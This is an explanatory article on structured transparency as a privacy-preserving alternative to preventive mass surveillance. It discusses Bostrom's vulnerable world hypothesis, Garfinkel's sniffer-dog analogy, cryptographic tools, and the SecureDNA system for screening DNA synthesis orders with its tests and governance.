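# Structured transparency as an alternative to preventive mass surveillance

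## Preventive surveillance and structured transparency: the background

Preventive surveillance is the monitoring of people, goods or messages to stop a harmful act before anybody carries it out. Airport screening is a small, familiar example. The most extreme form is a state that watches everybody all the time. Writers on catastrophic risk take that possibility seriously because some future technology might let one person do damage that now takes an army.

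Structured transparency is a proposed way to get the protection of preventive mass surveillance without watching everyone. It arranges a flow of information so that chosen parties learn chosen facts, under agreed rules, and nothing more. For instance, a customs officer might learn that one parcel contains a dangerous pathogen but nothing about the other ten thousand parcels or the people who sent them. The methods are partly cryptographic and partly institutional. A safe that opens only with two people's keys is an old example. The difficulty depends on what one wants to prevent, and the hardest case comes from a thought experiment about nuclear weapons.

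### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and black ones by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can draw balls but cannot put them back.

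The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it. The world also lacks a reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. "Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than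 50 percent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he says it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

In his main illustration, "easy nukes," he asks what a government could have done if making a nuclear bomb had required only passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had a bomb.

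Secrecy would fail quickly. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would leave groups of expelled physicists guessing at the reason, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the same method on their own. Restricting materials is a good policy for uranium, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Even if a government outlawed glass production and confiscated window panes, pieces of glass would remain scattered across the country.

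Deterrence fails for a different reason. It works only on people who mind the punishment. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred, which would be over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. Even certain capture wouldn't stop them, and it would come after they had destroyed a city. A few hundred people acting separately, with one bomb each, could do enough damage to count as devastation.

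Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might remove only 5 or 10 percent of the risk. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. He suggests spreading this uncertainty roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders, that is 5 to 10 percent of the range, which fits his estimate.

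He calls this kind of danger a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to qualify. If a bomb of a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. A monitoring system that caught nine plots in ten would save most of the cities in the bomb case but only postpone the disaster in the pathogen case.

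If secrecy, material controls and deterrence have failed, the remaining option is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom says that whether a state could do this depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether it looks different from behavior that nobody wants to forbid. He acknowledges that surveillance of citizens does little about some dangers, such as a technology that tempts states to strike first, in which case the attacker would be a state. More limited measures give partial protection against dangers narrower than "easy nukes." He mentions background checks in certain laboratories, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of selling everyone a machine. His argument for watching everybody applies to the general case, in which nobody knows in advance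 what the black ball will be.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes one form that really intensive policing could take, the High-tech Panopticon, and gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio to the cloud, where AI algorithms classify the wearer's activity in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station," where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer over an audio link for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in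 places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.

The price in the example is about $140 per person per year, or roughly $1.1 trillion for eight billion people, which Bostrom puts at less than 1 percent of world GDP. He argues that the whole world could afford the system if the cost fell that far, but he does not estimate that it will. He adds that the system might save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. Encryption would not block the surveillance, since a camera at the user's neck can see the screen and the keyboard.

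Bostrom's Panopticon already includes privacy protections. The software blurs intimate body parts, and it can redact faces and name tags and release them only when an investigation needs them. AI systems and human overseers monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom sketches a variant in which the software sends an anonymized clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities get the identified version only if at least ten of them think it warrants a closer look.

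To be an alternative, structured transparency must therefore differ from the tag by more than blurring. The difference is in the order of events. The tag records everything first, and the safeguards then govern who may look. This creates a complete record of everybody's life, and whoever controls the safeguards can lift them.

Bostrom concedes that preventive surveillance has many drawbacks. Better tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority or a dominant ideology could impose itself on every part of life, and people with unusual lifestyles or unpopular beliefs could no longer take refuge in anonymity. People who believe that everything they do is recorded might become guarded and conventional, and stop saying anything provocative. The global government he discusses alongside surveillance would be a single point of failure,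 since people might never get to try an alternative if a bad enough ideology captured it. Even an idle system of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" has drawbacks, because it may make oppression more likely once somebody decides to switch it on.

He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh all this, a reservation that accounts of his argument tend to omit. When he presented the idea in a TED talk in Vancouver, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran the story as *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He argues only that a *general* capacity to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, backed by mass surveillance, and that this is one reason in favor of such policing, to be weighed against the others.

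The argument is urgent because a blogger might turn a published laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within a week, while a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused, and he mentions structured transparency by name in this context. The designers could require several independent stakeholders to give permission before the system runs, and could release to each decision-maker only the specific information she legitimately needs. He suspects there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a system that does its official job very well and still resists other uses to some extent. He also warns that somebody could subvert the project while building it, that design flaws could surface only after years of normal operation, and that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire imitations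 elsewhere without the same democratic safeguards.

### The bag and the dog

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had made a fuller case for this kind of design in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference. He began with two bad futures. In one, surveillance grows until it damages the political institutions that people care about. In the other, it remains too weak to stop small groups that have acquired cheap means of causing mass harm. The usual view is that any reduction in one danger increases the other.

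In his example, a police officer faces a bag that may contain a bomb. With no tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfect, the officer learns the single fact that matters for security. A more accurate dog also protects privacy better, because every false bark leads the officer to open an innocent person's bag. The search is also easy to hold to account, because the owner can see that a dog did the sniffing and hear whether it barked.

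The underlying difficulty, he says, is that information is "lumpy," meaning that an institution often can't learn one simple fact without gaining access to many others. A phone company needs to know whom its customers call and when, and from those records it could work out that one of them is having an affair and another is receiving chemotherapy. The dog makes it possible to learn the one fact without gaining access to the others.

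Garfinkel compares software to a sniffer dog because it could screen records without a human looking at most of them. Unlike an officer's thinking, a program's source code is often open to an auditor's inspection. Software is also less prone to some human abuses, such as looking up partners and exes, which staff at the US National Security Agency did often enough to have a term for it, "LoveInt." Garfinkel further points out that analysis doesn't require collection, since cryptography allows an agency to analyze data that it never collects in readable form.

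Garfinkel describes a second trade-off, between security and accountability. Agencies prefer to keep their rules for selecting people secret, arguing that anyone who knows a rule can dodge it. But the public then cannot tell whether a rule is fair or whether officers follow it. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, in which an agency can often use cryptographic proofs to show that it still applies the approved rule, and that the rule has certain fairness properties, without publishing it.

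The aim is to make the trade-offs less severe. This doesn't remove them, and he thinks it implausible to deny that they exist. Less severe trade-offs should appeal even to people who don't care about privacy, because others do, and their opposition would defeat a plan to put cameras in every home.

The example of the bomb-sniffing dog favors structured transparency, though. Explosives give off a scent that clothes and letters lack, whereas the imaginary easy bomb is made from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A handler can also retrain the dog to find drugs or cash, and the search would look the same to the person holding the bag.

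### Four problems with sharing information

Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, in *Structured transparency* (2020, revised 2024), turned this line of thought into a general framework that covers any exchange of sensitive information, including surveillance. They start from the idea that people mostly want information to flow *appropriately* rather than be locked away. A patient, for example, is happy for a doctor to know a diagnosis but not an employer. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, trace that view to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity" and list four obstacles to appropriate flows.

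The *copy problem* is that nothing technical stops whoever receives a piece of information from using it as they like, though laws may forbid misuse. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows*, a lesson from a group that builds privacy software, gives pirated music as the classic case, since the first buyer of a song can pass it to every other potential buyer. Preventing this by force would require very invasive software on everybody's computer, because computers work by making copies.

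The *bundling problem* is another name for lumpiness. A driver's license shows a bartender the customer's name and home address when he only needs to know that the customer is over 18. He can't ignore the rest, because the photograph and other details make the date of birth believable. OpenMined makes the same point about a security camera over a front door, which records every neighbor and dog to capture the 0.01 percent of footage that might matter. Some bundles are artificial, because someone in a position of power could separate the information but prefers not to.

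The *edit problem* is that the recipient of a record can't tell whether the holder altered it before sending it. A laboratory could submit a doctored logbook to an inspector, or a company could pass an audit with one AI model and then sell another.

A trusted third party can deal with copying, bundling and editing, but it then knows more than anyone, which creates the *recursive oversight problem* (or recursive enforcement problem). OpenMined gives the example of a student who works with medical records. To prevent misuse, the supervisor keeps the data on her own machine and watches what the student does. But the supervisor can now misuse the data, so the university has to watch her, and somebody else has to watch the university.

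The 2024 revision of *Structured transparency* ranks these problems, with the copy problem first. No one can currently solve it, and it grows quickly because a collaboration of *n* parties involves *n*(*n* − 1) separate decisions to trust somebody with data, or six for three parties and ninety for ten. The bundling, edit and recursive problems make it worse, but these can be solved in many cases. The modest practical advice that follows is to send fewer facts, and only the right ones, since nobody can control a fact once it has been sent.

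### Five components

The framework then breaks a well-designed information flow into five guarantees, and a system can provide any combination of them. An age check on a phone at the door of a bar illustrates all five.

| Component | What it guarantees | At the door of the bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input privacy | Somebody can process the data without seeing it | The doorman never sees the date of birth |
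| Output privacy | The result does not let its recipient work out the data behind it | The doorman gets one yes or no, and can't go on to ask "over 19?" and "over 20?" until he has the exact age |
| Input verification | The data came from a genuine source | The licensing office's digital signature vouches for the date of birth |
| Output verification | The agreed computation was the one that ran | A proof shows that the "yes" came from comparing the date with the legal age |
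| Flow governance | Nobody can change the flow without the consent of those with a stake in it | The bar can't add a question about nationality on its own |

With paper records, privacy and verification conflict because a tax auditor has to read the accounts to check them. Bluemke and colleagues argue that combining input privacy with output verification largely removes this conflict, because an auditor can then run a test for fraud, confirm that it ran correctly, and see only its result. The framework thus addresses the recursive problem of who oversees the overseer, since an auditor who never holds the data needs much less oversight.

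Flow governance is the hardest of the five guarantees to enforce mathematically. Cryptography can require five keys to change a rule, but it can't determine who gets the keys or whether all five holders answer to the same minister. The framework is also neutral about the purpose of surveillance. A government could fully satisfy the other four guarantees and still identify everyone who reads a banned newspaper, while keeping all other information about citizens private.

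### The tools and what they assume

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases, and one of them has 12. It splits the 12 into three random-looking shares, such as 57, 81 and 74, whose sum ends in 12. It keeps one share and gives one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own numbers. Each hospital then adds up the shares it holds, and only the sum of all three subtotals is informative. The method guarantees that nobody learns more than the result and what it implies, provided that the parties don't all collude (some protocols need just one honest party, others a majority). It doesn't protect against a hospital that enters a false number.

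*Private set intersection* is a computation that reveals which entries two or more lists share and, usually, how long the lists are, but nothing else about them. A common method has each party encrypt both lists with its own secret key, using a kind of encryption that gives the same result in either order. Matching entries still match after both encryptions, and neither party can undo the other's. Scrambling the entries without a secret key would be too weak for something like phone numbers, since a party could scramble every possible number and compare the results. The method relies on honest lists, because a party that adds a thousand names out of curiosity will learn which of them are on the other party's list.

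A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the textbook example, someone wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colors. The friend hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would guess correctly half the time in one round, but would get twenty rounds in a row right only about once in a million tries. The friend never learns which ball is red. Practical versions rely on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. They prove claims about the data the prover has supplied, so even a flawless proof about a logbook is worth little if the dangerous experiment was never recorded.

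A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a chip that runs known code on data that the chip's owner or operator cannot read. The chip can sign a statement of which code it has loaded, and a remote party can check that statement before sending any data. Enclaves are usually much faster than purely cryptographic methods, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has found a way to read the chip from outside, for instance by measuring its power consumption.

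*Differential privacy* protects individuals in published statistics by adding random noise to the results. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105, so an observer learns very little about that person from the result. The guarantee depends on someone keeping count of the questions, because each new answer adds its ε to the total. In a statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Trask notes that when a platform has very few users, it can be difficult to mask individuals and still learn about the group.

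Differential privacy suits a health agency that counts infections in a city, but it is nearly useless for preventive policing that tries to identify one attacker. A good alarm has to depend heavily on that person's data, which the definition of differential privacy forbids. A system built to pick out individuals must get its output privacy in some other way, chiefly by revealing very little about very few people.

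Computing and communication requirements are a further limit. Bluemke and colleagues noted in 2023 that homomorphic encryption, a way for one party to compute directly on encrypted data, needed heavy computation even for relatively simple tasks. Multi-party computation needed less computation but many more messages between the parties, and the field still lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. Despite these limits, Eric Drexler (in *Security without dystopia*, 2024), Michael Nielsen (in his 2023 notes on Bostrom's hypothesis) and Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) have sketched designs that address the danger of mass destruction directly.

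### Four questions for any monitoring system

A bomb-sniffing dog has a specific target, while the Panopticon's algorithms look for "suspicious activity," which can mean whatever the system's operators decide. Even with a precise target, a small error rate makes most alarms false when attackers are extremely rare.

An account of what a surveillance system reveals, and to whom, has to cover the people it flags wrongly and the people it never flags, as well as the guilty. A sniffer dog leaves no record of the bags it passes, whereas the freedom tag uploads everything it records, even when its wearer does nothing of interest for years.

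If controls are voluntary, a determined attacker can go to a state that hasn't adopted them. Bostrom concludes that, for a weapon that could start a pandemic and kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls.

*Who can change the rule?* Somebody can add to the list of things to look for, perhaps for a purpose that no one approved at the start, or after a new government has taken over the system. It matters whether that takes a vote in parliament and the consent of several independent key-holders, or only a software update that nobody outside the agency can see.

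## SecureDNA: checking DNA orders without reading them

Biologists can order DNA by mail. They type a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T into a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and print DNA itself. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's first safeguards to that experiment. At the time, DNA cost more than $10 per base pair (one letter plus its partner on the opposite strand). The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

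SecureDNA is a free service that checks DNA orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins without letting the people who run the check read the orders. Biologists and cryptographers from the United States, Europe, Israel and China wrote the paper describing it, and they took no government money so that the project would stay politically neutral. Of the systems that already work, SecureDNA comes closest to Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog. Its target is narrow and, unlike Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass and metal, has a physical chokepoint, because a virus designed on a computer has to pass through a synthesizer before it can infect anyone.

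### Two secrets

Baum and colleagues compare screening DNA orders to the software that recognizes banknotes and stops printers from copying them. But a list of hazards needs frequent updates, because biologists keep finding new viruses, while new currencies are rare. A list of the most dangerous sequences, with the criteria for recognizing them, would also help an attacker, whereas a forger gains little from a printer's rules for spotting banknotes.

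Customers also have secrets to protect. A company may reveal its next drug when it orders a gene, and some laboratories buy benchtop machines so that no supplier sees their designs. These customers would have good reason to avoid a screening service that insisted on reading every order.

Giving both secrets to a trusted company to compare would recreate the recursive oversight problem, because that company would hold the unpublished designs of much of the biotechnology industry and a catalog of pandemic threats.

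In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) report that the SecureDNA team told them the secrecy of the hazard list was not very important, in part because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team cared far more about keeping orders secret, because they worried about adoption. The important exception is a newly discovered threat, because scientists who put one on a public list would be announcing that it is credible. In 2024 every entry in the database came from a publicly known hazard, so the ability to conceal new ones had not yet been used. Sherman and colleagues think the list's secrecy matters, and they point out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret.

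### From a plain comparison to a divided key

Cryptography is better suited to exact comparison than to biological judgment, so SecureDNA's designers turn screening into a matching problem. Software cuts each order into short overlapping stretches of fixed lengths, the shortest 30 letters long, and checks whether any of them appear on a list that biologists prepare in advance. The list contains stretches from known hazards, along with predicted variants, and leaves out stretches that also occur in harmless organisms.

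In the simplest version, the supplier sends each order to whoever holds the list, who can then read every customer's designs. Sending the list to every supplier instead would keep the orders private but reveal the list to all of them.

Hashing alone would not keep the stretches secret. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random, always gives the same output for the same input, and can't be run backward. The supplier and the list holder could both hash their stretches and compare only the results, but anyone who saw the hashes could recover the stretches by hashing guesses until one matched. Four possible letters in 30 positions give 4³⁰ combinations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and a cluster of computers that tried a trillion per second would get through them all in two weeks. Hashed phone numbers are even easier to recover because there are far fewer possibilities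 to try.

The designers could mix a secret key into the hash so that outsiders can't compute it. But the supplier and the list holder would both need the key for their hashes to match, and either could then use it to test guesses against the other's data.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the keyserver, which applies it to data that its operator can't read. Cryptographers call this method blinding. The example below uses small numbers and arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the supplier's software has turned one stretch of an order into the number 3, and the keyserver's secret key is 5.

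1. The supplier picks a random blinding exponent, here 4, and computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to the keyserver.
2. The keyserver raises 12 to the power of its key. 12⁵ = 248,832, which leaves 18, and it sends 18 back.
3. The supplier removes the blinding with the exponent 3. 18³ = 5,832, which leaves 13.
4. The supplier sends 13 to the database, which holds the hazards after the same treatment with the same key.

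The result is what the keyserver would have produced from the original number, since 3⁵ = 243 also leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The blinding cancels because powers of 3 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters. The two blinding exponents multiply to 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the key is the only exponent left.

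The keyserver's operator has seen only the number 12 and can learn nothing about the order from it. If the stretch had turned into 2 instead of 3, a blinding exponent of 10 would also have produced 12, and some exponent would do the same for every other possible starting number (apart from 1, which the software would avoid). Since the supplier picks the exponent at random, each of these starting numbers is equally likely to have produced 12. The supplier sent 12 and got back 18, so to learn the key it would have to find the exponent that turns 12 into 18. A few tries are enough with numbers this small, but nobody has published a practical way to do it with numbers of realistic size.

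The supplier could still submit guesses and see which ones match. The keyserver prevents this by limiting the number of requests to what real DNA synthesis could plausibly require. The 2024 prototype has a capacity of ten billion base pairs a year, and at that rate, trying every possible 30-letter stretch would take roughly a hundred million years.

A single keyserver is still a weak point. A thief who stole its key could reveal both the orders and the list, and an outage would stop DNA synthesis around the world. So the final design divides the key among several servers. In the paper's example there are five, and any three are enough.

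The method, which comes from Adi Shamir, a co-author of the paper, hides a number in a curve. For example, the key 5 can be hidden in the curve 5 + 2x + 2x², with each value replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The key is the curve's value at x = 0. Servers 1 to 5 receive the values at x = 1 to x = 5, which are 9, 6, 7, 1 and 10. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the key, but any two fit every possible key equally well.

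Servers 1, 2 and 3 each raise the blinded 12 to the power of their own share and return 4, 9 and 16. The supplier's software combines these as 4³ × 9⁸ × 16, which equals 18 modulo 23, the same number that the single keyserver returned. The exponents 3, 8 and 1 depend only on which three servers responded. Nobody reassembles the key at any point, so this is a small example of secure multi-party computation.

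Two of the five servers can go offline without stopping the service. The servers replace their shares periodically, for instance every two weeks, and old shares can't be combined with new ones, so a thief would have to break into three servers within the same period.

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier, or the benchtop machine | The whole order, the verdict, and which publicly known hazard it matched | The rest of the list, and the key |
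| Operator of one keyserver | Blinded numbers, and how many there are | The order, the list, and the finished hashes |
| Operator of the database | The finished hashes, the length of the order, any overlap with earlier orders, and which hashed entries matched | The letters of the order, and the hazards in readable form |
| Scientist who adds a hazard | That hazard | Other scientists' additions, if the system keeps them separate |

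SecureDNA hides orders from the checker but not from a commercial supplier, which must read the sequence to make the DNA. The supplier could copy a customer's design as easily as before. The benefit is greatest on a benchtop machine, where no one outside the laboratory sees the sequence.

The database operator also learns slightly more than the verdict, as is usual in systems meant to reveal only an answer. It sees the length of each order, which Baum and colleagues regard as biologically irrelevant, and overlap between two orders could reveal that two customers are working on the same thing, though not what it is. The system also counts the matches to publicly known hazards under each supplier's or machine's certificate (its digital ID), because an odd pattern might mean that someone is trying to extract the list.

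Along with the verdict, the supplier gets a signed and dated statement of how many stretches the service checked and against which version of the database. This is output verification, one of the five components, and a supplier could use the statement in court to show that it had followed best practice. Input verification is weaker, because the statement covers only what the supplier submitted, and the system assumes that the supplier wants to avoid making hazards. Mathematics can't ensure that suppliers cooperate, so that has to come from law, commercial interest, or hardware that won't print without a verdict.

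### What the 2024 test found

Baum and colleagues ran the system on real orders that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already filled. The orders included more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling over 67 million base pairs. About 61 million came from biological research, and the other 6 million encoded computer files, since some companies store data in DNA.

About 96 percent of the sequences matched nothing. Most of the rest matched only sequences that also occur in harmless organisms, or sequences from listed organisms that laboratories everywhere use as standard tools. The team had already removed the first group from the working list for that reason, but kept it in the test version for analysis. The system flagged roughly 0.9 percent of the genes (0.86 percent in the paper's text, 0.91 in its figure). It would have refused 0.41 percent and let the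 other flagged genes through with an alert. Many of these came from human viruses that nobody currently regulates.

A manual check of every flagged gene found no random false alarms. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched. None of the data-storage orders triggered a flag, which is a good test because their sequences have nothing to do with biology and any match would have been a coincidence.

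"No random false alarms" describes sequences, but in surveillance the false positive that matters is a harmless person whom the system flags. The result is less perfect by that measure. The system refused 0.41 percent of the 150,000 genes, or about 600. The orders were anonymous, so nobody can say for certain who placed them, but presumably nearly all came from ordinary researchers who study pathogens. The system can recognize a dangerous sequence very well but cannot detect the customer's intentions, just as the sniffer dog also barks at a demolition engineer.

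Many of the refused genes appeared to be variants that a single customer had ordered in bulk. The paper estimates that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would meet a first refusal, which is few enough for people to look into each one.

The test provides much less evidence about sensitivity, the share of real threats that the system catches. In a separate check, the team used sequences from every species on the control lists of the US, the EU and the Australia Group, a group of states that coordinates export controls, and the system detected all of them. This shows that the system finds what is on its list. Catching an attacker who is trying to avoid detection is harder, and ideally people other than the system's builders would test for that.

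Speed and cost were minor obstacles. Checking a typical order takes less time than loading most web pages, and the prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year. SecureDNA's developers estimate that $50,000 of hardware could handle several trillion base pairs a year, enough for all the world's DNA synthesis for five years, and that a benchtop machine could do its part of the work on a $50 computer. Bostrom's freedom tags, by comparison, would cost around $1.1 trillion a year. The comparison is unfair in several ways (the $50,000 doesn't cover staff, and the tags would monitor everything), but it shows roughly how cheap monitoring becomes when the target is a single well-defined fact. The general complaint that privacy-preserving computation is slow also applies less here, since exact matching needs only a few simple operations per stretch of DNA.

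Baum and colleagues expect better protein design to gradually make screening less effective, though they think screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that screening software could miss some proteins that AI had redesigned. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that major providers updated their methods in response. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio supports work on screening, but its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it a lower priority.

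The paper suggests that, in the longer term, suppliers could store the hashes of past orders and trusted parties could each keep a piece of the old keys. After a catastrophe, the trusted parties could combine the pieces and search old orders for a hazard that nobody knew about at the time. Until then the archive would be unreadable. This might deter attackers who mind getting caught, but not the apocalyptic residual, who by definition don't mind. The archive would also be a permanent record of everyone who passed screening, even if several people would have to agree before anyone could read it.

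### Laboratories with permission

A system that refuses dangerous DNA to everyone would keep vaccine makers from getting the DNA they need. Suppliers that already screen orders often review such requests by hand, checking who the customer is and sometimes calling the biosafety office at the customer's institution. SecureDNA instead uses an exemption token, a signed digital permit listing the hazards a laboratory may order.

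The SecureDNA Foundation delegates the authority to sign by issuing a certificate to a national biosafety authority, which issues certificates to local biosafety officers. An officer approves a laboratory's list, and the head of the laboratory can extend the permission to its members. To use it, a researcher needs either a one-time code or a login device that costs $20 to $30. If a company makes the DNA, it must ship the order to the laboratory's registered address.

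Baum and colleagues give the example of a group developing a poultry vaccine. The group asks for two permissions, one for ordinary influenza A and one for the highly pathogenic avian strains. Separate permissions are necessary because most influenza strains share long stretches of genetic sequence with the dangerous ones. The permission for ordinary influenza A doesn't cover sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic virus or to other hazardous strains, each of which needs its own permission.

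When someone uses a token to order a known hazard, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. Someone who orders harmless DNA reveals almost nothing to the service, while someone who orders a pathogen has to show who they are and leaves a record with at least three people. It seems right that the people with the most power to do harm get the least privacy.

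The tokens also bring human judgment back into an automated system. The mathematics can prove that an officer signed a permit, but not that the officer asked sensible questions first. Automation helps mainly by handling the routine cases so that the officer doesn't have to.

### Who controls it

The SecureDNA Foundation launched the system in late 2022. Sherman and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, later used software to search version 1.0.8 for logical flaws in how its parts exchange messages. They presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026.

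The reviewers found a flaw in authentication, the step in which two machines verify each other's identity, but they did not break the cryptography. Authentication worked in only one direction, so the servers could not verify which client was connecting. This weakened the limits on requests that protect the hazard list. The SecureDNA team adopted the reviewers' fix in version 1.1.0.

That is a fairly good outcome for a first outside review, which was possible because most of the code is public. The reviewers still had to reconstruct parts of the design from the code, because the written descriptions were too vague to analyze. The team also told them that SecureDNA relies partly on monitoring for unusual behavior, and that the monitoring code is not public. The review left some things out, including the biology and ordinary programming errors.

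Their description of how the system is administered matters more for the political question. They call the foundation the "singular root of trust." It generates the key, issues the top certificates in each of the three hierarchies, processes certificate applications and releases the software updates. In the 2024 prototype, the database and three keyservers all ran on Amazon's cloud. Dividing a key among several servers protects it from an intruder who breaks into one of them, but much less from a single organization that operates them all, or from a court that orders that organization to act. Sherman and colleagues describe the launched system as a network of independent authorities, which is better, but the operators still depend on the foundation if they all install its updates.

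In the ideal design, no single person knows everything on SecureDNA's hazard list, and scientists can add new threats without telling even the people who run the servers. (The security analysis, however, describes a curator who sees the readable list.) This secrecy would make it hard to notice an entry that doesn't belong there, such as a company's patented gene or a sequence that a government wants to keep from its rivals. SecureDNA partly addresses this case of Garfinkel's trade-off between security and accountability. When an order matches a publicly known hazard, the supplier gets enough information to display the matching stretch and look up its source, so a customer can see the reason for a refusal and dispute it. Once the database contains secret hazards, a refusal based on one could come without an explanation.

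Even so, a captured SecureDNA could do only limited damage. A new owner could block research or favor one company over another. It could not use a list of DNA sequences to find dissidents, because DNA orders contain nothing about politics, and that limit on the data protects people at least as much as the encryption does.

### Who has to screen

The protection that screening offers is limited by the share of DNA orders that go through it. In 2024 Baum and colleagues wrote that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, account for an estimated 80 percent of global DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works at SecureDNA, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Both figures can be right if a few large companies make most of the DNA. They cover screening of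 every kind, so neither shows SecureDNA's market share.

Suppliers that say they screen orders may also do it poorly. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test by a red team (people who play the attacker to find weaknesses) in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped material they should have withheld.

Screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster than its competitors. Mandatory rules would remove this advantage, which is one reason large DNA companies have asked for them. A free service like SecureDNA reduces the cost, and its designers hope it will persuade governments to require screening where they have been afraid of putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

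As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires every supplier to screen. The United States has come closest, by attaching conditions to federal research funding. The government first published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House decided that recipients of federal life-science research funding would have to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework within 90 days.

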